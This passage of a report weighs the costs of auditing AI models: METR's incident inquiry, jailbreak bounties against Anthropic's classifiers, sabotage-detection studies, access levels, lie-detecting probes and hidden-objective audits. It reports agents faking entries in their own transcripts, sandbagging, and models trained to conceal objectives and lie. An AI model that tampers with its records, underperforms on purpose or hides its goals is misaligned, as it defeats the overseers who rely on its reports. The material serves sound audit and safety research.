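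The larger set was useful. METR took 100 random messages from the board and had an agent search the transcripts for the author of each. The agent found the exact action behind 93 messages and the likely source of six more, which is good evidence that few of the agents involved were missing from the set. The third visit also revealed that agents had been faking entries in their own transcripts, so that the record showed one command while the computer ran another. An earlier search for deception had missed this. A search aimed at tampering found at least 96 transcripts with such fakes, though it missed some.

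Extra computing was less useful where nobody had time to read the results. The analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages, and METR says it could make little use of the final results of three of the twelve searches. The agents also made mistakes that took a while to find. One left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and another reported differences between two datasets that didn't exist. METR thinks a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but that people alone could not have done a similar investigation in the time available.

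A slower and more careful inquiry would cost much more. METR has reportedly put a rigorous two-month version at over $10 million.

### What donated credits cost

The cost of the computing is ambiguous because METR, the auditor, paid nothing for credits with a list value of $400,000. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) used the list value in a headline about what the investigation cost. OpenAI's own cost was probably different from both figures.

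Suppose that running the models costs a developer 40% of the list price, including a share of the cost of the machines. Then providing $400,000 of credits costs it $160,000, or perhaps little more than the electricity if the machines would otherwise have been idle. If the credits displaced paying customers, the cost would rise towards the list price. Displacement is a realistic concern given the high rate limits on METR's last visit, because serving hundreds of millions of tokens a minute takes a lot of hardware at once. Only the developer knows which case applies, and it has commercial reasons to keep its margins private.

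Credits can also be worth less to the auditor than the same amount in cash. METR's were for OpenAI's models, and GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for about 5% of the agents in the incident under investigation. METR noticed no lies in Sol's analysis but could not rule them out. With cash, and OpenAI's permission to share the data, it could have paid for a second opinion from another company's model. (Whether donated credits compromise an auditor's independence is a separate question from what they are worth.)

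Some compute has no list price. OpenAI gave METR a version of Sol without the usual safeguards for part of the analysis, and auditors often test models before release. The price of a similar public model is a reasonable substitute if the auditor names that model.

It can be hard to tell which credits an audit used. METR uses the tokens it gets from AI companies for research and engineering as well as evaluations, so the total on its account isn't the cost of its audits. The total can also include stolen usage. METR (2026) reports that an attacker obtained one of its access keys and, over three weeks, used about $600,000 worth of credits that a developer had given it for free. That is one and a half times as much as the whole Hugging Face inquiry used. METR didn't notice partly because its normal work already involves huge numbers of tokens and frequent spurious errors about rate limits. METR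 lost no money on the credits, but the developer still had to serve the attacker's requests. Auditors who want to report costs accurately need to record usage separately for each project, ideally with a separate key for each.

### Why a dollar total isn't enough

Dollar figures go out of date as providers change their prices. Readers could halve an old bill if all prices fell by half, but prices for different kinds of token can change separately. If the provider in the example halved its input prices, fresh and cached, and kept its output price the same, the $3.15 run would cost $2.20. Readers could work that out only if they knew how many tokens of each kind the run used.

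Token counts also have limits, because they depend on the model. Different models can split the same text into different numbers of tokens, and a newer model might finish a task in fewer steps or write much longer reasoning. An audit that cost $22,000 with one model could cost half or double that with its successor, even at the same price per token. Readers therefore also need the exact model version.

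They also need to know which software runs the agent, since it controls how much history is sent and when the agent stops. The benchmark-auditing study recorded that its main audit used Claude Opus 4.7 through a fixed version of Anthropic's Claude Code. For a comparison with BenchGuard, a rival auditor, the study used the older Opus 4.6 because BenchGuard's published results came from that model. Using the same model meant that a better result could not be due to a newer model instead of the auditing method.

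METR's total could correspond to very different numbers of tokens, depending on their type. At the illustrative prices, $400,000 buys 16 billion output tokens, 80 billion fresh input tokens or 800 billion cached input tokens. Another team planning a similar inquiry would need to know which of these it was buying, because better caching might greatly reduce a bill made up mostly of fresh input but would hardly change a bill for output.

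## Auditor hours, and what red-teaming programmes got for them

An auditor gets a bill for computing, but has to record its own staff's hours during the work and decide which ones to count. The figures below are for a hypothetical audit of a language model's safeguards.

| Work | Mainly done by | Active hours | Hourly rate | Cost | Elapsed time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoping and contracts | Senior auditor, lawyer | 40 | $200 | $8,000 | 4 weeks |
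| Building test tools | Engineer | 80 | $120 | $9,600 | 2 weeks |
| Testing | Engineer | 60 | $120 | $7,200 | 1 week |
| Checking flagged results | Subject specialist | 100 | $150 | $15,000 | 2 weeks |
| Writing and corrections | Senior auditor | 50 | $200 | $10,000 | 3 weeks |
| Answering the auditor's questions | Developer's staff | 70 | $150 | $10,500 | Throughout |
| Total | | 400 | | $60,300 | 12 weeks |

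Testing takes 60 of the 400 hours, so an auditor who reported "60 hours of testing" would be accurate but would omit 85% of the labour.

Hours spent improving tools can save more money than they cost. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) describes two weeks of work on the software around a model that the institute was testing for hacking skill. The improved software needed only about 13% as many tokens to reach the same success rate. If the work took two engineers a total of 160 hours at $120 an hour (invented figures), it cost $19,200. The institute would recover that after running tests that would have cost about $22,000 in tokens with the old software.

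An auditor's active hours are a poor guide to how long an audit takes. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), which tests AI agents on the paperwork of financial audits, estimates how long human auditors need for the same documents. Its estimates leave out waiting for clients and outside parties to reply, review by senior staff, and the rework that follows. Leaving these out is reasonable when comparing auditors with an agent that gets all its documents at the start, but a client planning an audit would need to add them. Delay can also be a problem in itself, because a developer may release a model before the auditor has finished.

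An hour from a biosecurity specialist isn't interchangeable with an hour from a newcomer, so auditors can record hours separately for each role, with a line on each person's experience. A single average rate would hide a switch from two specialists to ten novices.

### Recording time in the 90-minute study

*Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, from November 2026, is a good model for recording active time. A researcher carried out ten AI safety experiments honestly and then produced twelve sabotaged versions. Each of 25 auditors received between one and ten of the resulting records and had to judge whether each was sabotaged and how. They completed 104 audits. The 90-minute clock counted only active work, not unattended runs or writing, and computing was unlimited. After 30, 60 and 90 minutes, the auditor stopped and gave a probability of sabotage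 and five guesses at what the saboteur had done, with a fix and a confidence for each guess. The auditor also described how they had spent the last half-hour.

After the full 90 minutes, the auditors could barely tell sabotaged experiments from honest ones (an AUROC of 0.59, where guessing would score 0.5). They fully identified planted flaws in only 17% of the cases where they could have.

The checkpoints are the most useful part of the study for measuring cost, because they show what the auditors gained from each extra half-hour. The final answers alone could not have shown whether the auditors needed all 90 minutes.

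The record is less complete for everything except active minutes. Auditors estimated what they had spent on their own experiments, but 13 of the 104 audits have no estimate, and the estimates exclude the AI agents that auditors used to read the records. To calculate a full cost, an auditor would also need a separate record of writing time, start and finish dates, and a metered computing bill.

Auditors were also asked about their experience. Among the fifteen who answered and had a score for finding major flaws, experience had no clear relationship with performance. This is weak evidence that experience doesn't matter, because the group was small and some of them audited only one or two experiments.

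### What red-teaming programmes paid and found

In a bug bounty, a developer offers money to outsiders who find flaws. Several AI bounties have targeted jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that get around a model's safeguards. A universal jailbreak works on most or all harmful requests in an area, such as chemical weapons, and is much more useful to an attacker than one that works once.

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures for its bounties, which tested Constitutional Classifiers, separate AI models that screen conversations with the main model for dangerous content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a programme on HackerOne, a platform that runs bounties for companies. Anthropic received 800 applications and invited 405 people, of whom about 183 took an active part. Participants tried to get the model to answer ten harmful questions and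 could earn up to $15,000 per report. They worked an estimated 4,720 hours and submitted 113 reports, none of which contained a universal jailbreak. Anthropic still paid $95,000 in partial rewards for answers to some of the questions.

Sharma and colleagues estimated the hours by dividing the usage logs into fixed blocks of time and counting the blocks in which each participant had used the system. They then calibrated the result against a survey in which participants were paid $50 per response to report their own hours. The 90% interval runs from 3,242 to 7,417 hours, and the researchers warn that self-reports may have pushed the estimate up. The survey is still useful because logs alone miss the time people spend thinking away from the keyboard.

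In February 2025 Anthropic opened a week-long public demo with eight questions about chemical weapons. According to the company's web post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants did so in the last two days, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and the four shared $55,000.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares bounty results for four versions of the safeguards, with top rewards of $25,000 to $35,000. It counts "high-risk vulnerabilities", attacks that got usable answers to more than five of eight questions. An answer was usable if its detail score was at least half that of an unprotected model's answer.

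| Version of the safeguards | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries per vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on input and output | 695,000 | 13 | 53,000 |
| Single combined check | 226,000 | 2 | 113,000 |
| Two-stage check | 569,000 | 5 | 114,000 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 198,000 |

For the production version, the paper also estimates that participants spent 1,736 hours in total. The person who found the one vulnerability took 30 hours, less than 2% of that total. Someone planning a similar programme should allow for all 1,736 hours, because nobody knows beforehand which participant will succeed.

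Government testers instead rely on a small team of salaried specialists. The UK AI Security Institute tested the safeguards of two models, released six months apart, against requests for help with biological misuse. One of its experts needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for the earlier model, using a publicly known weakness. The later model took over 7 hours. At a hypothetical rate of $150 an hour, the cost of expert time rose from $25 to more than $1,050, excluding the cost of training such an expert, which takes years.

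Figures like these apply only to the kind of request that the experts tested. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that one model took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Developers had put most of their effort into a few categories. A report that a model "took 5 hours to jailbreak" could therefore overstate the time needed by a factor of 30 for a reader who cares about a different risk.

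### Why bounty payments understate the cost

Dividing Anthropic's $95,000 by 4,720 hours gives about $20 an hour. The demo paid an average of about $15 an hour, but 335 of its 339 participants got nothing. Anthropic didn't announce a prize until two days after the demo opened.

At an illustrative $100 an hour, the time spent on the HackerOne programme was worth $472,000, about five times what Anthropic paid. The 90% interval for the hours gives a range of $324,000 to $742,000. The demo's hours would be worth $370,000, nearly seven times its prizes.

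Some participants would have taken part without pay, because they enjoyed the challenge or wanted the reputation, so $100 an hour may be too high a figure for their time. But it is a fair figure for a regulator that wants its own staff to do the same testing, because employees expect wages whether or not they find anything.

The payments also exclude the developer's own work. Anthropic had to screen 800 applicants, write and test the questions, build a grading system, run the model and check the reports. Some of this work saves time later. Cunningham and colleagues found that giving participants sample questions with the marking criteria improved submissions and made reports easier to evaluate.

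Paying only for success affects who takes part. If a participant has a 1 in 200 chance of winning $15,000, the expected reward is $75. A professional who charges $100 an hour would stop after 45 minutes. People who stay longer either have other reasons to take part or think their chances are much better, and some of those who think so will be wrong. A large bounty can therefore attract thousands of hours of work without attracting many of the best attackers.

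### Cost per finding

The cost per finding is the total cost divided by the number of distinct, confirmed flaws:

cost per finding = (computing + testing time + checking time + share of set-up) / distinct confirmed findings

If testing time is already valued at a full wage, the total should exclude prizes, because they pay for part of the same hours and adding them would count that part twice.

The formula is simple, but both halves can be measured in several ways. The table shows four defensible answers for the same week of testing in Anthropic's demo. All four exclude the company's own costs, which it hasn't published.

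| What counts as a finding | Cost measured by prizes | Cost measured by time at $100 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| A universal jailbreak (1) | $55,000 | $370,000 |
| Any success on all eight questions (4) | $13,750 | $92,500 |

The highest figure is 27 times the lowest. For the HackerOne programme, the cost per universal jailbreak can't be calculated because there were none. Nine of the reports showed substantive answers to more than six of the ten questions, and counting those nine as findings gives about $10,600 in payments per finding. An auditor who finds nothing at the chosen standard should report the hours and zero findings, and not lower the standard afterwards to get a cost per finding.

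Someone also has to decide which findings are real. One report in the HackerOne programme looked like a universal jailbreak until Anthropic traced it to a mistake in how engineers had connected the classifiers to the model. An auditor of the whole product would count that as a serious flaw, but a researcher comparing classifiers would not. Sharma and colleagues concluded that the highest-scoring reports mostly exploited weaknesses in the grading rather than really beating the safeguards. Better grading would have reduced the number of findings and raised the cost of each.

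Findings also differ in seriousness. In 2026 Anthropic opened a HackerOne programme for jailbreaks that unlock the hacking abilities of its Claude Fable 5 model, and published a draft scale for rating them from 0 to 4. The rating depends on how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others could discover it. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below it.

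On such a scale, a plain count can rank the worse method first. If each level is four times as serious as the one below, a level-4 jailbreak is 64 times as serious as a level-1 jailbreak. A method that finds twenty level-1 jailbreaks for $20,000 costs $1,000 per finding, while one that finds a single level-4 jailbreak for the same amount costs $20,000 per finding, even though that jailbreak is more serious than the other twenty combined. Auditors can avoid this problem by reporting the number of findings at each level alongside the total cost.

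Ratings can also change with time. Anthropic's example is a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been severe before anyone else could find the flaw, but would rate 0 today because every scanner detects it. An old programme's cost per finding may therefore count flaws that nobody would now pay to find.

### Diminishing returns, and hours that find nothing

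The first hours of an audit usually turn up the easy flaws, and later flaws take longer to find. The checkpoints in the sabotage study show how quickly the search can slow down. The auditors had 155 chances to identify a planted flaw, counting each flaw once for every auditor who examined the experiment containing it. A half-hour on each of the 55 audits of sabotaged experiments adds up to 27.5 hours of active work.

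| Period | Full identifications by the end | Net gain | Active hours per extra identification |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 30 minutes | 22 | 22 | 1.25 |
| Next 30 minutes | 27 | 5 | 5.5 |
| Last 30 minutes | 27 | 0 | – |

The last half-hour had some value, because the number of partial identifications rose from 8 to 14. Auditors sometimes dropped a correct diagnosis from a later report, so the net gain understates the number of new discoveries. Still, the second half-hour took more than four times as much auditor time per identification as the first.

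Three people who each work for 30 minutes may find more flaws than one person who works for 90. When the researchers combined three 30-minute reports on the same experiment, the reports earned 39% of the available marks for major flaws, compared with 25% for a single 90-minute report. This comparison overstates the advantage of the three short audits, because the researchers knew the right answers and could keep the best diagnosis from each report, which an auditor of a real system couldn't do. It also excludes the time it takes to instruct three people and write three reports.

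When a team finds no flaws, the rule of three works for hours as well as queries, provided the team's average rate of finding flaws is steady. The HackerOne programme found no universal jailbreak in 4,720 hours, which gives 95% confidence that the rate was below one per 1,570 hours. That rate depends on both the system and the team, and the result can't be used to separate their effects. A very good team might find a jailbreak every 50 hours in a system where a weak team would never find one.

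A long bounty with no winner is better evidence of what its participants could do than of what a determined expert could do. The bounty participants who tested Anthropic's two-stage check made 569,000 queries without finding a jailbreak that got detailed enough answers to all eight questions. Cunningham and colleagues report that experts working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for the same system, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. The UK AI Security Institute says it has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested.

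An auditor can learn more by giving the same team a system with known flaws. If the team finds most of them, its failure to find any in the real target is some evidence that the target has few. Testing successive versions of one system also helps, because results on the earlier versions show what the team can do. For example, the UK institute's experts broke one model in minutes, so the hours they needed for the next were probably due to better safeguards.

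Small counts limit this kind of comparison. Testers found one vulnerability in the production version of Anthropic's safeguards in 198,000 queries. If it had been as weak as the version with separate checks on input and output, that many queries would have revealed 3.7 on average. The chance of finding only one or none would have been about 12%, assuming the queries were independent. The production version is probably stronger, but the bounty alone doesn't prove this. Anthropic had also replaced half the questions and changed the rewards between the two campaigns.

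### People and automated auditors

The sabotage study also ran nine AI models as auditors, with no person involved until the grading. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were among the best.

| Measure | People with AI help | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active human time per audit | 90 minutes | None | None |
| Planted flaws fully identified, average | 17% | 32% | 26% |
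| AUROC | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Audits per experiment | 3 to 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Flaws at least partly identified by all audits combined | 17 of 33 | 17 of 33 | 17 of 33 |

The human auditors spent more than 80 active hours on the sabotaged experiments. Two runs of either model found as many flaws as all the people combined, even though the models, unlike the people, were not allowed to run experiments. The people also had AI help, but from older models. The gap between people and models could be partly luck, since there were only ten research questions and one saboteur, and the 95% intervals for the differences include zero.

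People fully identified one flaw that no model noticed, and the best models each found some that no person did. Even so, for major flaws, two Fable 5.1 reports combined scored 56%, compared with 52% for one Fable 5.1 report and one person's, and 38% for two people's. In this study, someone who already had one Fable 5.1 report would have gained slightly more from a second than from paying a person for 90 minutes.

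Somebody has to check the models' suggestions, which reduces the saving. On the sabotaged experiments, 191 of the 1,067 suggestions from the nine models (18%) matched a planted flaw. People did a little better, with 64 of 259 (25%). A suggestion that matched no planted flaw may still have been useful, since it might have pointed to an honest mistake. The auditors' confidence was little help in telling correct suggestions from the others, with medians of 30% and 20% respectively.

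Failed runs also belong in the cost. *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks* (2026) used Claude Opus 5.5 to look for faults in small medical models by reading their weights. Seven early runs each lasted 66 minutes and produced about 480,000 tokens without an answer before the researchers stopped them. At the illustrative rate of $25 per million output tokens, each run would have cost $12, or $84 for all seven. That is cheap, but if a tool often fails this way, counting only its successful runs understates the cost per finding.

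At such prices, checking can easily cost more than running the tool. In an invented example, an AI auditor examines 100 research projects at $12 each and makes four suggestions about each one. A specialist paid $120 an hour spends 30 minutes checking each suggestion, and 18% turn out to be real.

| Item | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Running the tool | 100 × $12 | $1,200 |
| Checking | 400 × 0.5 hours × $120 | $24,000 |
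| Total | | $25,200 |
| Confirmed findings | 18% of 400 | 72 |
| Cost per confirmed finding | $25,200 / 72 | $350 |

Checking costs 20 times as much as running the tool. Counting only computing gives a cost of about $17 per finding. If only 45 of the 72 suggestions described distinct flaws, the full cost would be $560 per flaw. Making computing free would cut the total cost by less than 5%, but halving the number of false alarms would save $9,840, or 39%. For a tool like this, an auditor should be willing to pay several times more per run for a model that raises fewer false alarms.

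Automated red teaming produces even more to check. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) made hundreds of thousands of attempts to get the two models to respond to 7,826 harmful requests. Three AI judges then re-examined every apparent success and decided by majority vote. If there had been 10,000 apparent successes, a person spending two minutes on each would have needed 333 hours. AI judges avoid most of that labour, but a vote doesn't remove mistakes that the judges share, so a person still needs to check a sample.

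Automatic graders can also fail in ways that affect a whole programme's result. The one in Anthropic's public demo refused to grade about 1% of submissions. Rerunning it would have changed the outcome of only 0.26% of them, but a single successful jailbreak can decide the headline result. Anthropic therefore regraded the submissions of two participants who had fallen one question short.

Some checks are possible only for the developer. Kovacs reported in *SecurityWeek* that Anthropic investigated examples from a researcher who claimed to have got dangerous output from Fable 5. The company concluded that some of the text hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest was general information that was already public. It also reviewed recent usage for signs of successful attacks. A developer has an interest in rejecting such claims, but outsiders without its logs would have struggled to establish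 where the text came from. The hours a developer's staff spend on these checks are part of the total for a finding, even when the finding turns out to be false.

Better tools can reduce the time each check takes. The UK AI Security Institute has released Transect, an open-source program that helps evaluators follow what an agent did, choose which parts of the record to examine closely, and check their interpretation against the record.

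Checking flags takes much more time for each real flaw found when flaws are rare. About half of the experiments in the sabotage study were sabotaged, but in normal use the share might be 1%. At that rate, if auditors flagged every project they thought at least 50% likely to be sabotaged, 10,000 audits as accurate as the human auditors' would flag about 55 sabotaged projects and 3,435 honest ones. If each flag took two hours to follow up, that would be nearly 7,000 hours, or 127 hours for each sabotaged project caught. Raising the threshold to 70% wouldn't have helped these auditors, because they would have raised fewer false alarms in total but about 93 for every real case, up from about 63.

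## Access as a cost, and what can replace it

An auditor who can see inside a model may need fewer queries and fewer hours than one who sees only its answers. But access also imposes burdens, few of which are billed. The developer risks leaks and gives up staff time, and the auditor has to protect whatever the developer shares.

### What the developer gives up

What a developer exposes depends on the level of access. The table draws on two papers about outside evaluation: *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) and *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025).

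| Access | What the auditor gets | What the developer risks |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Answers, perhaps from a version without safeguards | Misuse of the unprotected version |
| Grey-box | Word probabilities, or the ability to train the model further on the auditor's data | Clues to the model's size and design, and to ways around its safeguards |
| White-box | Activations and gradients (which show how small changes to the input or weights would change the result) | Reconstruction of parts of the model |
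| Outside-the-box | Training data, documentation, internal test results | Loss of trade secrets, exposure of personal data, copyright claims |

The secrets can be very valuable to a rival. Bucknall and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival that learned a year's worth of improvements could match the developer's performance with roughly a third of the computing.

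*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* describes interfaces that reduce the chance of a leak by running the auditor's analysis on the developer's servers, so the weights never leave. Someone still has to check what the auditor receives. According to the paper, sharing a small part of the weights would probably be harmless, but certain combinations of weights and activations could let an auditor reconstruct the model's parameters. A developer may therefore need a specialist to review unusual requests.

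Building such an interface is mostly a fixed cost, so a developer who says deep access is too expensive may be thinking mainly of the first audit.

Giving evaluators more time can cost the developer more than any of this. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days, or four weeks, as appropriate for most model evaluations, whereas Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Three extra weeks cost little if the developer is still finishing the model, though evaluators may then test a different version from the one it releases. If the model is ready and would bring in an extra $5 million a week, the delay costs $15 million.

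### What the auditor takes on

An auditor who holds developers' secrets has to protect them. METR sorts its data into four tiers, and the two most sensitive cover material from non-public models and companies' confidential information. METR keeps both behind internal barriers, so not every researcher can work with them.

In March 2026, an attacker stole METR's access key. A researcher had been running AI agents on a personal rented server, using an app built largely by prompting an AI. A flaw in the app silently disabled the login. The attacker found the site and asked an agent for its key. The key gave access only to public models, so the damage was limited to the stolen credits.

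In May, hackers who may have wanted access to frontier models probed METR's systems for weaknesses and tried to trick its staff. METR turned off nearly all its public services, and its own access to sensitive data, while it worked out how far the attack had gone. Around the same time, METR had accidentally left open a way into a database of unpublished results, which mistakenly included some from its sensitive tiers. An independent researcher reported the fault, and METR paid a bounty. METR found no sign that the attackers had obtained any non-public data.

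METR has since hired a security lead, planned further hires, bought more help from consultants and moved its public services onto separate systems. It hasn't published what these changes cost. If security staff and consultants cost an auditor $600,000 a year (an invented figure), that would add $60,000 to each audit if it did ten a year, or $300,000 if it did two. Deep access is therefore hardest for small auditors to afford.

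Auditors also need to keep their test questions secret. When a test runs on the developer's servers, the developer can record the questions, and a model trained on them may score well without having improved. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test whose creators used only a "semi-private" set of questions on OpenAI's o3 model and held back the fully private set. If questions leak, the auditor has to pay for new ones. Special hardware might protect both sides' secrets, but the early trial that Bucknall and colleagues discuss could run only standard test sets and still revealed the model's design to the evaluator.

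Working at the developer's offices lets the auditor examine a model without taking anything off site, but the auditor has to travel and has less control over the work. Developers may also want a say in what the auditor publishes, as OpenAI had in METR's Hugging Face inquiry. METR even sent its account of its own security incidents to several AI companies before publication, and changed some of the wording in response. Most outside evaluations are voluntary, so a developer who dislikes an evaluator's terms can decline. An auditor may therefore accept less access than the job needs, which harms the people who rely on the report.

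### What deeper access can save

Word probabilities can replace many repeated queries. If a model answers yes to a question 70% of the time, an auditor who sees only the answers has to ask about 320 times to estimate that rate to within 5 percentage points (1.96² × 0.7 × 0.3 / 0.05²). If the developer reveals the probability the model assigned to "yes", one query is enough. This works mainly for short answers with a few possible values, and the auditor still needs as many different questions.

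Gradients can save even more in a search for inputs that make a model fail. With white-box access, an auditor can use them to calculate in one pass how each part of the input affects the output. Without it, the auditor can estimate these effects by changing the input slightly and watching the output. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers, so changing them one at a time would take about 150,000 queries for a single step of the search. Better methods need fewer queries, but *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* argues that many black-box attacks are just inefficient versions of white-box ones.

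The paper's case goes beyond efficiency. Queries can't guarantee that a model has no hidden flaw, because there are too many possible inputs to test and a flaw may appear only in response to a particular trigger. The model's internals might provide evidence that a flaw is absent. For example, if no detector can tell from a chatbot's activations whether the user is conservative or liberal, the chatbot probably isn't pandering to users' politics. This inference is only as good as the detectors, though, since weak ones would also find nothing.

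*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats black-box access as the minimum for a useful audit. It points out that the same test works on any kind of model, the results describe what the system actually does, and the developer exposes less. The paper leaves open when an auditor needs more access, which experiments can help to answer.

### Trading access for data and computing

Goyal and colleagues tested this in November 2026 by varying three resources together. For each kind of audit, they did the following:

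1. They chose a question for the auditor and a way to score the answers.
2. They collected models or transcripts for which they knew the right answer.
3. They trained a probe, a small neural network that reads whatever the auditor can see and gives an answer.
4. They repeated the training for each combination of access, number of queries and probe size (their measure of computing), and scored each probe on cases it hadn't seen.
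5. They drew curves through the combinations with equal scores, much as contour lines on a map join points of equal height.

The access scale started with the model's output, went on to the raw scores or word probabilities behind it, and then added hidden layers, the stages of calculation between input and output. If a curve passed through both "output only, 1,000 queries" and "one hidden layer, 100 queries", an auditor without access to the hidden layer could do equally well with 900 more queries.

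| Question | Models audited | Queries | Probe size (trainable numbers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How large is the gap between two groups? | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | 500 to 200,000 |
| Did the developer report the model's real answer? | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | 500 to 100,000 |
| Is the model's reply a lie? | 4 language models | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model | 1,200 to 30,000 |

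For measuring fairness gaps, data and computing mattered more than access to internals. Using a larger probe cut the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. With reasonably large probes, more queries cut it by 0.04 to 0.10. Access to internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the outputs already contain the information needed to measure the gap.

In the second task, a dishonest developer runs the model on a different input and passes off the result as the answer to the auditor's query. With outputs alone, the AUROC stayed at about 0.50 regardless of the number of queries or the size of the probe, because a yes or no doesn't reveal which input produced it. Adding the raw score raised the average AUROC by 0.08. The last hidden layer added another 0.06, the first hidden layer added 0.05, and the middle one added almost nothing. Even with full access,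 the average was only about 0.69.

To study lies, Goyal and colleagues used transcripts in which the model had a hidden instruction either to answer truthfully or to deceive. They gave the probe the question and the reply but not the instruction.

| Transcripts | AUROC without hidden layers | AUROC with one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.73 | 0.92 |
| 3,000 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

On average, thirty times as many transcripts didn't quite make up for lacking access to one layer. Access to each further layer raised the AUROC by 0.01 or less, so a developer could have kept most of the model hidden without making the audit much worse. Results varied by model. With only the reply text, the AUROC was 0.78 for Mistral's model and 0.91 for Google's Gemma, and for Mistral's model, extra data could make up for the missing layers.

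These results didn't carry over to new kinds of lie, such as a model denying that it knows something after a user reveals a harmful purpose. With all the data and full access, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one kind of lie, the probes for two of the models did no better than guessing. More examples of the original kind made probes with hidden-layer access slightly worse on the new kinds, by 0.015 to 0.028 on average. An exchange rate between access and data that holds for one kind of lie may therefore be useless for another.

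### What the curves leave out

The classifiers in the first two tasks take only five numbers as input, so those results may not apply to large commercial systems. The fairness probe also learned from 1,155 similar classifiers whose true gaps were known, which a real auditor would rarely have. Goyal and colleagues kept that number fixed, so the curves don't show how the results would change without them.

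Probe size is a poor guide to the total cost of computing. A probe with 30,000 trainable parameters costs almost nothing to run, but extracting activations from a 70-billion-parameter model costs far more, and the "compute" on the curves excludes that extraction. The finding that more compute helps little with detecting lies therefore applies only to making the probe bigger. It doesn't show whether an auditor should spend $10,000 on having a capable AI model read the transcripts.

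The experiment may also underestimate what an auditor can learn from text. The lie probe received each question and reply as compressed word counts, without word order. A good language model could read the replies as written, which might narrow the gap between text and hidden layers.

The curves also overstate performance, because each point shows the best of 64 runs, chosen by its score on the test cases. If the runs were independent and their scores had a standard deviation of 0.03, the best would typically be about 0.07 above the average. An auditor who trains one probe should expect the average score. Choosing the best run also inflates scores most for the combinations whose results vary most, which can distort the shape of the curves.

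Finally, the experiment can show how many transcripts would replace access to a hidden layer for one task, but not what revealing that layer would cost the developer.

### Searching for hidden objectives

In 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and had four teams with different levels of access look for it. A team with the weights and training data found the objective, but the team that could only query the model didn't. *AuditBench*, by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), reports that three of the four teams succeeded.

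This result is suggestive, but it comes from only four teams. If access made no difference and exactly one team was going to fail, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team without access. Seeing the training data may also have mattered more than seeing the weights, and the two kinds of access have very different costs for a developer.

A team can't repeat an auditing game once it knows the answer. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) tested whether auditors could spot models that deliberately underperform. It had only one team of auditors, so it couldn't estimate a detection rate. Some techniques looked promising when the researchers tried them after the game, but by then they knew which models were underperforming.

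Sheshadri and colleagues made the game repeatable by replacing the people with an AI agent. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as constant flattery or a secret preference for Russia's interests, and trained the models not to confess. The agent could always chat with the target, and in most of the 13 set-ups it also had an extra tool. In each audit, it wrote 25,000 tokens and then made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour, succeeding if any was right. They ran 16 audits for each model in each set-up, about 11,600 in total.

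With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without using the target's internals. With this tool, a second AI model wrote varied opening texts, the target continued them as plain text instead of replying in a chat, and the agent read the continuations for clues.

White-box tools helped less. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by nearly 4 percentage points on models with the most effective training against confession. One tool, which adjusts activations to make the model more honest, cut the overall rate to 22.3% because the adjusted models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them.

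In one case, the agent had to discover that a target model was biased against AI regulation. It succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, in 8 with a tool that picks out concepts from the target's activations, and in 15 when a second AI model supplied the openings of the target's replies. An auditor who had tried only the first two methods would have concluded that white-box access was essential.

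These results fairly test what this agent could do with each tool, but they are weaker evidence of what the internals could reveal. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and often had useful evidence but didn't draw the right conclusion. A better agent might get more out of the activations. The runs also differed in cost, because the 25,000-token limit didn't count the tools' output, including all the text that the second AI model and the target produced.

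The best tools count as black-box, but an ordinary customer might not be able to use them, because they require the auditor to write the beginning of the model's reply or bypass the chat format. A commercial service may allow neither, and the auditor would then have to negotiate for this black-box access too.

An automated auditor's success in drawing out a behaviour can also depend on the background material it receives. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) found this by varying the material from nothing to a real codebase. More material didn't always make the tests more realistic. In one pairing of auditor and target, the average realism score was 8.30 with no material and 8.00 with an abstract, a difference that could be due to chance. Two audits with the same access to the model may therefore differ in the background material their auditors received.

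### Detecting lies with and without internals

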